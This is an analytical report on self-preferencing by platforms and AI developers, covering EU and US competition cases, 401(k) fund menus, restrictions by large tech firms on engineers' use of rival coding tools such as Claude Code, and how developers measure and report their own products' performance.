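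The Commission relied mostly on evidence about traffic and did not have to prove that anyone had paid more for a product. The case therefore establishes that Google favoured itself and that rivals suffered, but it provides much less evidence about what shoppers lost.

### Amazon's commitments and the Digital Markets Act

Most product pages on Amazon have a Buy Box, a panel that features one seller's offer beside the purchase button. Amazon chooses which offer to feature, and as a retailer it also competes for the spot. The European Commission's preliminary view was that Amazon's criteria unduly favoured its own retail business and the sellers who paid for its delivery services. In December 2022 Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer, and to show a second offer if it differed enough from the first in price or delivery.

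The Commission made these promises binding and closed the case without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law. At least part of the pattern had an innocent explanation, since customers value fast and reliable delivery and Amazon could vouch for its own deliveries. The settlement is weak evidence of bias, but it shows that a regulator can change how a company makes a choice without first proving its motive.

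The Google case lasted almost fourteen years, from the opening of proceedings in 2010 to the final judgment in 2024. The EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to be quicker. It applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that the Commission designates because many businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products or services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and its ranking conditions must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a gatekeeper is dominant or that its ranking has harmed competition, and the company can't defend itself by showing that favouritism made its service more efficient. This makes the rule easier to enforce, but favouritism can help customers in several economic models, and the rule may stop some of that too.

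### Amazon's own brands in search results

The United States has no equivalent law, but the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it ranked its own products above others it knew to be better (Waldfogel, 2024). An outsider can't test this by checking whether Amazon's brands rank highly, because they may deserve a high ranking.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, tried to separate merit from favouritism. They recruited 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and the results Amazon showed them. The data covered 228,281 results from 3,019 searches. Amazon's brands made up 1.3% of the results. In searches where they appeared, they cost $26 on average, compared with $38 for other products, and had more than twice as many customer ratings.

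The researchers compared products within the same search and adjusted for price, ratings, delivery, availability and how closely the product's title matched the search. For comparison, they also measured the advantage of sponsored products, whose sellers pay for a better position.

| Comparison | Places gained by an Amazon brand | Places gained by a sponsored product |
|---|---|---|
| Same search, no other adjustment | 6.2 | 7.1 |
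| Adjusted for product characteristics | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Adjusted, without special panels such as "Highly Rated" | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Adjusted, only searches that returned an Amazon brand | 2.9 | 8.3 |

Adjusting for merit reduces the raw advantage from about six places to about four. The remaining advantage is 30% to 60% as large as the one sellers get by paying. Brand familiarity doesn't seem to explain it, because well-known brands such as Duracell and Pampers had no clear advantage.

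Farronato and colleagues could not see how often shoppers clicked on or bought each product. If people buy Amazon's batteries more often than their price and ratings would predict, a neutral ranking would also move them up. A gain of four places is modest when an average search returns 76 results, and the researchers don't claim it harmed consumers.

Waldfogel's larger study, *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, covers more than 8 million results from 22 Amazon sites. Amazon's products ranked 24 places better on average than others with similar basic characteristics, a large advantage compared with those of 142 other popular brands. The study adjusted for product differences more crudely than the browser study did, so more of the 24 places may reflect merit. But the advantage had been about 30 places, and it shrank shortly after the EU designated Amazon a gatekeeper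 in September 2023. There is no obvious reason for Amazon's products to have become less deserving then, so the timing suggests that some of the advantage was deliberate. However, researchers who measured product visibility across three entire Amazon marketplaces found almost no evidence of self-preferencing. The answer seems to depend heavily on how researchers define a fair ranking.

### Fund companies that choose pension menus

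Many American workers save for retirement through a 401(k) plan, in which they divide their savings among a menu of investment funds. The employer hires a company to run the plan and help choose the funds. That company often sells funds itself, so it can put its own on the menu and decide whether they stay.

*It Pays to Set the Menu* (Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu, 2016) used data from 1998 to 2009 on 2,494 of these plans. Its design avoids much of the problem in the Amazon research because the same fund often appeared both on menus run by the company that sold it and on menus run by other companies. If the fund did badly, everyone could see the same returns, so any difference in how the menus treated it had to come from something other than the fund's quality.

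Among funds whose returns over the previous three years put them in the bottom tenth, outside companies removed 25.5% from their menus each year, while the companies that sold the funds removed only 13.7%. In the top tenth, both removed about 15%. The pattern was similar among funds that were on both kinds of menu at the same time. Performance also mattered less when companies added their own funds. A fund in the top tenth was about nine times as likely as one in the bottom tenth to be added to an outside company's menu, but only three times as likely to be added to its own company's menu.

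Pool and colleagues followed American share funds for another year to test whether fund companies keep their own weak funds because they know them best and have good reason to expect a recovery. The poor performers that their own companies had kept fell short by a further 3.96% a year, after adjustment for risk and investment style. Poor performers kept by outside companies did significantly better, so any private information the fund companies had did not help savers.

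The rest of the companies' menus is easier to defend. Their own funds tended to charge lower fees than outsiders' funds, and more of them were simple index funds. Across all the funds kept on the menus, the companies' own did no worse than outsiders'. The harm came from keeping their own poorly performing funds, and savers did little to avoid it by moving their money. Employers may have had a reason to tolerate this, since a company that can promote its own funds may charge the employer less to run the plan.

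American law already required the people running these plans to act solely in savers' interest, but favouritism towards average funds nearly disappeared only after 2006, following a wave of lawsuits and a pension reform. Before then, a company's odds of removing its own average fund were 54% of its odds of removing an outsider's, and afterwards they were 91%. For the worst funds, the figure rose only from 48% to 52%. Legal pressure seems to have had the least effect where companies had the most to lose, because dropping a failing fund from a menu takes savers' money out of it just when other investors are leaving too.

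This is a closer parallel than Google or Amazon to an AI developer choosing tools for its engineers. A shopper can skip Amazon's own batteries, but an employee has to pick from the menu, much as an engineer has to work with the tools her employer allows. In both cases, the important decision is whether to keep a product that has fallen behind, and whoever decides can cite inside knowledge to justify keeping it. A developer with a second-rate coding tool may say that the next version will be much better, and because AI is improving so quickly, the developer will sometimes be right.

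An AI developer bears much of the loss from using a bad tool, whereas the loss from a bad fund falls on savers. We should therefore expect developers to be less likely than the fund companies were to stick with a bad product of their own. A test modeled on the pension study would compare how long a tool's maker and other companies keep using the tool after it falls behind its competitors.

### Meta AI in WhatsApp

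Competition authorities have started to apply the reasoning of the Google case to AI. In July 2025 the Italian authority began investigating Meta for building its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, where users couldn't remove it. That October, Meta changed its terms so that companies whose main product was an AI assistant could no longer offer it through WhatsApp's service for businesses. A shop could still use AI there to answer its customers' questions.

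Meta first offered to let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which the European Commission considered too high for them to sustain. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while it completed its investigation, or face a fine of up to 10% of annual revenue (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta had five working days to comply, according to *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (The Straits Times, 2026). The order lasts until June 2029 unless the investigation ends sooner. It is a precaution against lasting damage to competition and does not settle whether Meta broke the law. Meta said it would appeal.

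Meta has argued that WhatsApp's business service exists for companies to talk to their customers, and that supporting general chatbots would take substantial resources. It also complained that OpenAI would get free use of a service that European businesses pay for. In its full decision, summarised in MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the European Commission rejected Meta's claims that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

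The hardest of these questions is whether rivals need WhatsApp. It is similar to asking whether comparison sites could replace the visitors they got from Google. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, from ICLE, a research centre wary of early intervention, points out that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot have other ways to reach users. Smaller assistants such as Luzia and Zapia have no distribution of their own. The paper also argues that an assistant inside an app can be more convenient than a separate one. That is a reasonable defence of putting Meta AI into WhatsApp, but it doesn't explain why other assistants had to leave.

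### Model suppliers and the customers they compete with

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to their models to companies that build products on them, and increasingly sell competing products themselves. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) examines the terms they set for these customers. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Google and OpenAI forbid customers from using their services or outputs to develop competing models, which leaves more room for rival applications.

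Anthropic has cut off several companies' access to its Claude models. In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool, when OpenAI was about to buy the company. That August it cut off OpenAI, which it said had used Claude to test GPT-5 before release. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor, another company's coding tool, while developing its own models.

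These decisions have an obvious business justification, since few companies willingly help a competitor build a rival product. Anthropic's chief science officer said of Windsurf that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". But Anthropic was also starting to sell its own coding tool, Claude Code, to the customers Windsurf wanted. Either reason would explain the decision, and we can't tell from the outcome how much each one mattered.

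Brookings argued in March 2026 that developers of AI applications who lose access to one supplier's models could switch to comparable models from other suppliers, or to cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. It was more worried that the few leading American suppliers might all exclude customers that compete with them. It favoured a ban on unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, but thought Congress was unlikely to pass one. Existing American law seldom forces a company to deal with its competitors. Brookings disclosed that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are among its donors.

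EU law would be a difficult route as well, because an excluded customer would first have to show that its supplier was dominant. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of business spending on these models at 40% at the end of 2025, ahead of OpenAI's 27% and Google's 21%. That is far below Google's share of over 90% in most European search markets, and the leading model supplier has changed recently.

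Suppliers' restrictions also make it harder to detect bias inside AI companies. If OpenAI's engineers don't use Claude, it may be because OpenAI prefers its own model or because Anthropic won't sell Claude to them.

### Staff purchases and self-assessment

None of these cases concerned what a company buys for its own staff, but their reasoning suggests that such purchases are almost entirely outside the rules. The Digital Markets Act's ban covers how a gatekeeper ranks products on a platform that other businesses use to reach customers. An AI developer that tells its engineers to use its own model isn't ranking anything for the public. ICLE adds that the Act may not cover standalone AI applications, however important they become, although it covers AI features that a gatekeeper builds into a designated service.

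The general law on dominant companies applies more widely, but it also starts from a principle that protects a company's purchases for its staff. The Court of Justice of the European Union repeated in the Google case that even a dominant company may in principle refuse contracts and keep for its own use what it built for its own needs. To challenge a developer's choice of coding tool, a rival would have to show that the developer dominated some market and that losing its staff as customers could shut out an equally good competitor, which is unlikely.

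A developer's published test scores look more like a ranking, because they place its model beside its rivals' for customers to compare. But rivals don't depend on Anthropic's launch page to reach customers the way comparison sites depended on Google. Laws against misleading advertising fit better, since they can apply to a company of any size. They work best against claims that someone can show are false or misleading, and an accurate score on a favourably chosen test is harder to challenge.

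Safety assessments are even further from the concerns of competition law, because a developer that underestimates the danger of its own model may not have disadvantaged any competitor. The pension rules are a more useful precedent, because they impose a duty on whoever chooses a plan's funds, regardless of that company's market share. But fund companies kept protecting their worst funds under that duty, even though the funds' results were far easier to check than a judgement about whether a model is safe.

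## How AI companies choose tools for their own staff

Between November 2025 and October 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which all make their own coding tools, restricted or discouraged their engineers' use of competitors' tools. The main outside tools were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can write, run and correct software with little supervision. Much of the public evidence comes from leaked memos and unnamed employees, who may be unhappier with the rules than their colleagues. It is fairly good evidence of what the companies did but weaker evidence of their reasons.

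### Rival explanations and what they predict

A company is self-preferencing if it stops its staff from using a competitor's better-value tool in order to protect sales of its own product. But it might adopt the same rule for reasons of cost, security, product feedback or law, and it would probably act slightly differently depending on the reason.

| Main reason | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|
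| Cost | Spending limits on every tool, which loosen if the rival cuts its price |
| Code security | Similar limits on all outside tools, few exceptions for teams with valuable secrets, and wider access once a tool runs on servers the company controls |
| Feedback | Required use of the company's own tool, with no ban on using a rival's as well |
| Contract terms | Limits on teams that build competing products, and few limits elsewhere |
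| Self-preferencing | Limits on tools that compete with the company's own, even where they are safe, legal and good value |

A company can have several reasons for choosing a tool. Cost is also hard to classify as a reason, because in the tool-choice model a company that avoids paying a rival's profit margin saves itself money but doesn't save the economy anything.

The most useful evidence would be a trial, run before the decision, in which engineers did similar work with each tool and someone recorded the quality and full cost. Without such a trial, outsiders can look at who received exceptions, how the policy changed when prices or security arrangements changed, and which tools engineers used once they had a choice.

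### Amazon

Amazon released its coding tool, Kiro, in July 2025. That November, two senior vice presidents told staff in a memo that Kiro was now the recommended tool. Amazon would keep supporting the outside tools already in use but did not plan to add more. According to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*, the executives said the company used its engineers' feedback to improve its products. Amazon had already marked Codex "Do Not Use" in October, after assessing it for about six months. It briefly marked Claude Code the same way, but removed the label after a reporter asked about it.

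By February 2026, Amazon engineers needed formal approval to use Claude Code on code that runs live products. About 1,500 employees endorsed its adoption in an internal forum thread, according to a Business Insider report excerpted in Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*. Such threads attract people who already care about the question, so we can't infer from it what most engineers thought. Amazon replied that about 70% of its software engineers had used Kiro at least once in January.

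In May Amazon relented, making Claude Code available to staff and promising that Codex would follow a week later. It still maintained that its teams mainly used Kiro and said 83% of engineers used it, as Tangermann reported in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026) reports that security and compliance were central to Amazon's position. These are reasonable concerns for a company that holds so much customer data. But Kiro runs on Anthropic's Claude models, so Amazon's engineers were already using Claude to work on the company's code. Amazon was also asking staff to sell Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, before it let them use the tool freely. When it opened access in May, it supplied both outside tools through Bedrock. Checking a coding agent can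 take months because it can run commands as well as read files, but Amazon presumably thought Claude Code was safe enough to sell to customers.

Kiro's reliance on Claude also weakens the cost explanation, because Anthropic probably earns something when engineers use Kiro. A desire for feedback is a better explanation, because Amazon sent the memo about a week after making Kiro available worldwide, when reports from thousands of engineers would have been especially useful. Amazon also had the most to gain commercially at that time from being able to say that its own staff relied on Kiro.

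An engineer who uses both Amazon's tool and an outside one can report what the outside tool does better, so wanting feedback gave Amazon no reason to refuse new outside tools. That refusal looks more like self-preferencing than any other part of the policy. Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic casts some doubt on that interpretation, because Amazon also gains when Claude succeeds.

### Google

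In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Google barred most employees from using Claude Code and Codex, citing security. Employees with a business case could request an exception. Some teams at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, were using Claude Code, including some that worked on Gemini, Google's own model. Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding* includes an extract in which a former employee said, "You want the best people to use the best tool, even inside Google."

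Google was also pressing its staff to use AI. A former employee told Bloomberg that AI use counted in performance reviews. According to Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026), the company tracked how much people used its internal coding tool, Jetski, made training mandatory and required AI for certain tasks.

In September 2026 Google gave all its engineers access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model. Gemini remained the default, as Abdullahi reported in *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (2026). Engineers reached Claude through Antigravity, Google's own development platform, and each had a quota, according to IT之家's *谷歌调整内部政策，允许全体工程师使用Anthropic Claude* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. A Google spokesperson described the outside models as support for specialised uses.

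The earlier exceptions suggest that security isn't the whole explanation. Teams working on Gemini hold some of the secrets Google would most want to keep from competitors, so a company worried mainly about leaks would have exempted them last. But those teams may have worked under special safeguards, and Google may have delayed general access until it could provide Claude through a platform it controlled.

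The exceptions also suggest that Google kept the rest of its staff on Gemini for some reason other than a mistaken view of its quality. DeepMind engineers believed that Anthropic's latest coding models were better, and Google let some of its most important teams use them.

It is unclear whether cost explains the choice. Google's engineers often ran into capacity limits on internal tools because other projects needed the same computing power. When computing power is scarce, a company gives up more by running its own tool, which strengthens the case for buying from outside. But the quotas on Claude look like an attempt to control spending or ration a limited supply.

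Google also had a reason based on merit that outsiders can't easily check. It planned to build coding models trained on its private code, which it reportedly could not release publicly. Such a model might outperform Claude on Google's software even if it did worse on public tests.

### Microsoft

In December 2025 Microsoft gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code, and encouraged even designers and project managers with no programming experience to try it. In May 2026 it began withdrawing most of the licences and moving developers to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding tool made by its subsidiary GitHub. The change applied to the group responsible for products including Windows, Outlook and Teams, and Microsoft expected the group to stop using Claude Code by late June.

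The head of the group, Rajesh Jha, told staff that Microsoft could work directly with GitHub to fit Copilot CLI to its own code and security requirements. This is an advantage of owning GitHub, since Microsoft can only request changes from Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*, which summarises reporting by The Verge, unnamed sources gave a different reason, that cancelling the licences would cut Microsoft's expenses before its new financial year began on 1 July.

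Developers had preferred Claude Code, and Copilot CLI still lacked some of its features. Microsoft has also compared the two tools in a study, and the period when both were available provides better evidence of engineers' preferences than anything from Amazon or Google. But the engineers were not paying, and someone who never sees the bill may prefer a tool that does slightly better work at several times the price, even when it is a bad purchase.

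Microsoft was under pressure to cut costs. In October 2026 The Information reported, in *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude*, that Meta and Microsoft were trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude. Microsoft executives had expected to spend at least $1 billion a year on Anthropic's technology for internal use, but later cut the budget by more than a third. According to a less reliable summary, BriefTea's *Meta and Microsoft cut employee use of Anthropic's Claude AI*, Microsoft's cloud and AI group also lowered its monthly limit on AI spending per employee from $100,000 to about $10,000. If this is correct, the limit applied to AI spending in general, which supports the cost explanation.

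Microsoft's withdrawal of Claude Code is harder to attribute to cost alone, because the company kept Anthropic's models available inside Copilot CLI. The withdrawal saved money only if Copilot CLI does the same work more cheaply, or if engineers use it less than they used Claude Code. In the second case, part of the saving comes from useful work left undone. Kanchwala reported in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* that Microsoft said it had been directing staff to GitHub Copilot but that engineers could still choose other models. Letting each team spend one budget on whichever tool it preferred would have controlled costs without favouring Microsoft's product.

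### Meta and the limits in suppliers' contracts

In June 2026, Meta was building a coding tool, MetaCode, to reduce its dependence on Claude Code and Codex. It strictly limited how engineers in its applied AI engineering division used the two outside tools, according to The Information's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex*. Some of its restrictions had a legal reason. In one memo, Meta told teams to pause some tasks in case the tools' output got into its training data and caused "serious escalations with partner companies". It also barred engineers from using AI output to create test tasks, according to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*.

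The danger was distillation, in which a company trains one model on another's output and the first model gains some of the second's abilities. Suppliers forbid this, but their contracts differ in how much else they forbid. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bans customers from building competing products, including by training competing models, and lets Anthropic suspend a customer that it reasonably believes has broken this ban.

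OpenAI's *Business Terms* ban customers from using output to develop competing AI models, but a competitor's engineer could still use Codex to write payroll software. Customers may also use output to adapt models that OpenAI supplies, or to train a model that sorts or labels data if they keep that model to themselves. Anthropic's standard terms are broader, and using Claude Code to write a competing coding tool could break them even if nobody trained a model on the result. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta may have negotiated exceptions, so outsiders cannot tell how much the standard terms restrict these companies without seeing their contracts.

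Both suppliers promise not to train their own models on business customers' material, which answers part of the worry about code security.

Anthropic has cut off competitors whose engineers used its tools at work. OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, according to Anthropic's statement in a Wired report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. When Anthropic cut off xAI in January 2026, xAI cofounder Tony Wu told his team to expect "a hit on productivity", but said the loss would push the company to develop its own coding product. His email appears in Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*.

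A company that depends on a competitor's tool has a sensible reason to keep an alternative ready, even a slightly worse one, because access can be interrupted quickly. Windsurf had less than five days' notice in 2025, according to the news site State of AI. Anthropic's current terms require 30 days' notice to end a contract at will, but only "reasonable efforts" to give notice of a suspension. Suppliers can also limit use because they lack capacity, as Google did with Meta's use of Gemini, according to The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026).

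Contract terms explain Meta's June limits well. The limits applied to the division most likely to breach those terms, and they made it harder for Meta to build its own tool. A company that mainly wanted to promote MetaCode would be unlikely to do that.

The number of Meta employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 earlier in 2026 to about 30,000 by October. Meta had cut roughly 10% of its workforce in the spring. If Claude Code users lost their jobs at the same rate as other employees, layoffs account for about 6,000 of the 30,000 lost users. By October, more than 30,000 employees were using MetaCode, and over 6,000 were using Muse Code, a newer tool that Meta was also testing with outside customers. These figures come from IT之家's *消息称Meta和微软要求员工减少使用Claude，多用自家AI节省成本* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's October report.

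Even after the number of users fell, Meta spent over $105 million on Claude Code in 28 days, or about $3,500 for each remaining user. At that rate it would spend around $1.4 billion a year, enough to make a cheaper tool attractive even to a company with no plans to sell one. In June Meta was building a dashboard with spending limits and alerts, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta reverses its AI push, capping employee token usage* (2026). The limits are consistent with a wish to cut costs. But the dashboard would also steer staff towards MetaCode, and outsiders can't judge whether that saves money without knowing what MetaCode costs to run and how much work engineers get done with it.

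### Companies with no coding tool to promote

Some companies with no rival product also restricted Claude Code. Uber encouraged AI use, partly by ranking teams on how much they used it, and then spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Angelo's *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (2026). Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool.

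Goldman Sachs took Claude Code away from its bankers and traders but let its engineers keep it, according to State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026). The bank was then weeks away from taking Anthropic public, so it had some commercial reason to show enthusiasm for Anthropic's products.

By itself, a restriction on a competitor's tool is therefore weak evidence of self-preferencing. Uber's limit applies equally to different coding tools, whereas Microsoft and Meta steered people towards their own. A stronger test would compare many companies facing the same rise in Claude's price, some with their own coding tools and some without. Those with their own tools would probably reduce their use of Claude more anyway, since they have a cheap substitute. If a gap between the two groups remained after the researchers allowed for the substitute's quality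 and running cost, it would be evidence of self-preferencing.

### How compulsory use spoils usage figures

When engineers can choose freely between tools, the share who choose one is some evidence of how useful they find it, but that share mostly measures whether they follow instructions if their employer requires the tool.

Amazon published its 83% figure for Kiro as it was opening access to Claude Code and Codex, so the figure reflects a period when engineers needed approval to use Claude Code on live products. It is also unclear how much an engineer had to use Kiro to be counted. If 830 of 1,000 engineers used Kiro in a month, but 600 of them opened it once and did everything else in another tool, Kiro's share would be 83%, yet it would be the main tool for at most 230 people. Amazon also made the stronger claim that its teams were "primarily using" Kiro, but the 83% figure does not establish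 this.

Rewards for using AI also distort usage figures. At Meta, an employee created a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which ranked the top 250 AI users by how many tokens they used. Some staff inflated their totals, so the totals would have been a misleading measure of the tools' value, whichever company made the tools.

Google pressured its staff to use AI and banned competitors' tools, so most engineers who wanted credit for AI use in a performance review had to use Google's products. A spokesperson reported "tremendous adoption" of the internal tools, but under those rules we would expect high adoption even if the tools were mediocre.

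Requiring staff to use a company's own tool can still help the company find faults, because people who would otherwise have quietly switched to another tool have to report a problem or put up with it. The company should learn from their complaints, and treat the number of users as a result of its policy rather than as evidence of the tool's quality.

Once a company lifts its restrictions, engineers' choices again help show which tools they prefer. Amazon's staff have had access to Kiro, Claude Code and Codex since May, so the company could publish how much work each tool does and what each completed task costs. If most engineers stayed with Kiro, the earlier restriction probably did little harm. Google's quotas make this comparison harder because usage understates demand among engineers who want more Claude than their quota allows. Uber's separate limits for each tool have a similar flaw.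 If engineers had to divide one budget between tools, their spending would show which they considered better value.

### Protest, exceptions and customers' questions

Engineers are well placed to challenge a poor choice of tool because they see its results every day, and many have friends at companies that use something else. At Amazon, the challenge succeeded, but only about six months after the November memo. Publicity may have helped, since Amazon had dropped its "Do Not Use" label for Claude Code after a reporter's inquiry.

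Amazon's engineers also had a commercial argument against restricting Claude Code internally. Amazon was selling the tool through Bedrock, and one engineer, whom Tangermann quotes, expected customers to wonder why they should rely on a tool Amazon had not cleared for its own staff. The restriction could therefore reduce Amazon's sales. Microsoft had a similar reason for caution because it also sells access to Claude models.

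But customers' questions can also discourage an honest choice. A developer that lets its engineers use a competitor's tool may have to explain to customers why its own was not good enough. The easiest way to avoid that is to ban the competitor's tool or quietly allow it for a few teams.

Exceptions for elite teams also have mixed effects. At Google, they gave managers a direct comparison from people whose judgement the company trusted, but they also meant that some of the most influential engineers no longer needed the general ban to end. Other staff could see that only certain teams had Claude, and they were more frustrated because everyone was being pressed to work faster with AI. Google opened access about five months after Bloomberg reported the exceptions, but competition in AI coding was also growing, so we can't tell how much the complaints contributed.

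### When one model writes nearly all the code

Anthropic's engineers may seldom have a reason to try another company's tool. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic later said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to its production codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's leaders estimated the share at over 90% if scripts and experimental code were included. In an October 2026 securities filing, covered by Infobae, the company said that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September.

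Cherny, who is responsible for the product, gave the most flattering figure. It dates from January and is higher than the later ones, although Claude's share was rising. He may have been speaking loosely or counting something different. A more clearly defined measure produced a lower figure.

None of these figures compares Claude with another model. If Codex became better at Anthropic's work, Claude's share would stay above 90% until someone there tried Codex and persuaded colleagues to switch. The fund companies in Pool and colleagues' study also decided whether to keep their own products, and they did the most harm by leaving their worst funds on workers' 401(k) menus.

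Anthropic's choice of Claude Code has a good innocent explanation. Engineers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI used or asked for Claude Code even though their employers made alternatives, so Anthropic's staff might well have chosen it in a fair contest. OpenAI's terms also ban using its output to develop competing models. Much of Anthropic's code exists to develop such models, so writing it with Codex could break those terms.

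Anthropic could still test Codex on permitted work, such as its billing system or website. It could randomly assign a few dozen engineers to use Codex for a month, then have reviewers judge the code without knowing which tool produced it. Repeating the trial every few months would cost little for a company of Anthropic's size and would reveal if Claude fell behind. Recruits who have used other tools bring some of this knowledge, but they are self-selected and their experience soon goes out of date.

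Anthropic would also learn of a decline from lost sales, though less reliably. Two customers supplied about 25% of its revenue, and observers generally assume they are Microsoft and Meta. When Meta halves its number of Claude Code users, Anthropic can't tell from the lost business alone whether Claude has fallen behind, costs too much, or is losing to a tool that Meta prefers because Meta made it.

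## How developers measure and report their own products' performance

While Microsoft was paying for Claude Code, its researchers could compare it with the company's own Copilot CLI on real work. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), who all work for Microsoft, found that engineers finished 24.9% more code changes in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code.

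### Microsoft's study of two coding tools

The study drew on the records of tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers. The researchers compared engineers who used only one of the tools between 5 January and 29 April 2026 and who had regularly finished code beforehand. They excluded those with the very highest and lowest output, and they don't report how many engineers were in each group.

They measured output by counting pull requests merged within 28 days. A pull request is a set of code changes that an engineer proposes, and merging it adds the changes to the shared code.

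The researchers compared each engineer's weeks with a tool to the same engineer's weeks without one, using the model

log E[y] = a + t + β_C·C + β_A·A.

Here y is the number of requests one engineer merges in a week, a is that engineer's usual level, and t adjusts for anything that affects the whole company that week, such as a holiday. C is 1 if the engineer used Copilot CLI that week and 0 if not, and A is defined the same way for Claude Code. A coefficient β multiplies output by e^β, so the two results correspond to a β_C of about 0.22 and a β_A of about 0.11. An engineer who normally merges four requests a week would merge about 5.0 with Copilot CLI and 4.5 with Claude Code. The 95% confidence intervals run from 23.0% to 26.8% for Copilot CLI and from 9.4% to 13.6% for Claude Code, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

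The study compares each engineer only with herself, so a tool doesn't look better just because the fastest engineers chose it. But the comparison doesn't account for other differences between her weeks. She probably opens a coding tool when she has code to write and leaves it closed when she is in meetings all week, which would make both figures too high.

The comparison also treats a week with one day of use the same as a week with five. When the researchers pooled the two tools, output was 15.0% higher in weeks with three days of use and 50.1% higher in weeks with five or more. If Copilot CLI's users opened it on more days, some of its advantage would come from that.

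Microsoft made Copilot CLI available to engineers generally but, starting in late 2025, gave Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals, so the tools weren't distributed at random. A division maintaining an old product may merge many small fixes, while one building something new may merge fewer, larger changes. Two equally good tools could therefore raise the number of merged changes by different amounts.

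Engineers may also have used the tools for different jobs, the first explanation Murphy-Hill and colleagues offer for the gap. If one engineer uses Claude Code to reorganise a large program and merges one pull request, while another uses Copilot CLI to fix eight small bugs and merges eight, the second has the higher count regardless of whose work was more valuable. The researchers acknowledge that their measure favours small, frequent requests and may not detect a decline in quality.

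Their second explanation is that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, helped fit Copilot CLI to the way its own engineers work. In that case, Copilot CLI really would be the better tool for Microsoft, but other companies couldn't expect the same result. Copilot CLI can also run Anthropic's models, so the study provides little evidence about whose models are better.

The evidence that the tools helped in general is stronger. The researchers also compared early users of either tool with engineers who used neither, and estimated that output rose by 24.0%. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, as expected. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two tools.

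The authors say that nobody explicitly pressured them, but that working for GitHub's owner may have influenced their questions, design and interpretation. They call the result surprising, since public comparisons generally rate Claude Code higher. They also disclose that they drafted the paper and wrote the analysis code with GitHub Copilot, mostly running Anthropic's Claude models. These disclosures are unusually candid, but they don't help a reader work out whether the 13.5-point gap between the tools should be ten points or zero. A breakdown by days of use, division and size of change would help much more.

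The paper appeared in July 2026, after Microsoft began withdrawing Claude Code licences, and nothing in it suggests that the results led to that decision. The data stop just before Microsoft announced the withdrawal, because engineers who had to leave Claude Code would have looked as if they had chosen to switch to Copilot CLI. A randomised trial with blind review would have removed most of these doubts, and Microsoft could have run one while its engineers had both tools.

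### Choices that can raise a benchmark score

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, so differences in workload don't affect the comparison. But a developer that reports its own model's scores still chooses the tests, the competing models, the test setup, the number of attempts and which results to publish.

A developer can make its model look better than an equally good competitor by choosing which test results to publish. Suppose two models are equally good, each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the developer of one model runs both on 20 tests. On average, its model will score higher on ten of them, by about 2.3 points each. If the developer publishes only those ten results, customers will see its model ahead on every published test.

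The published tests may also not measure what customers care about. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did extremely well on hard reasoning tests, but *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported mostly negative feedback from users. Mowshowitz thought the model could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted.

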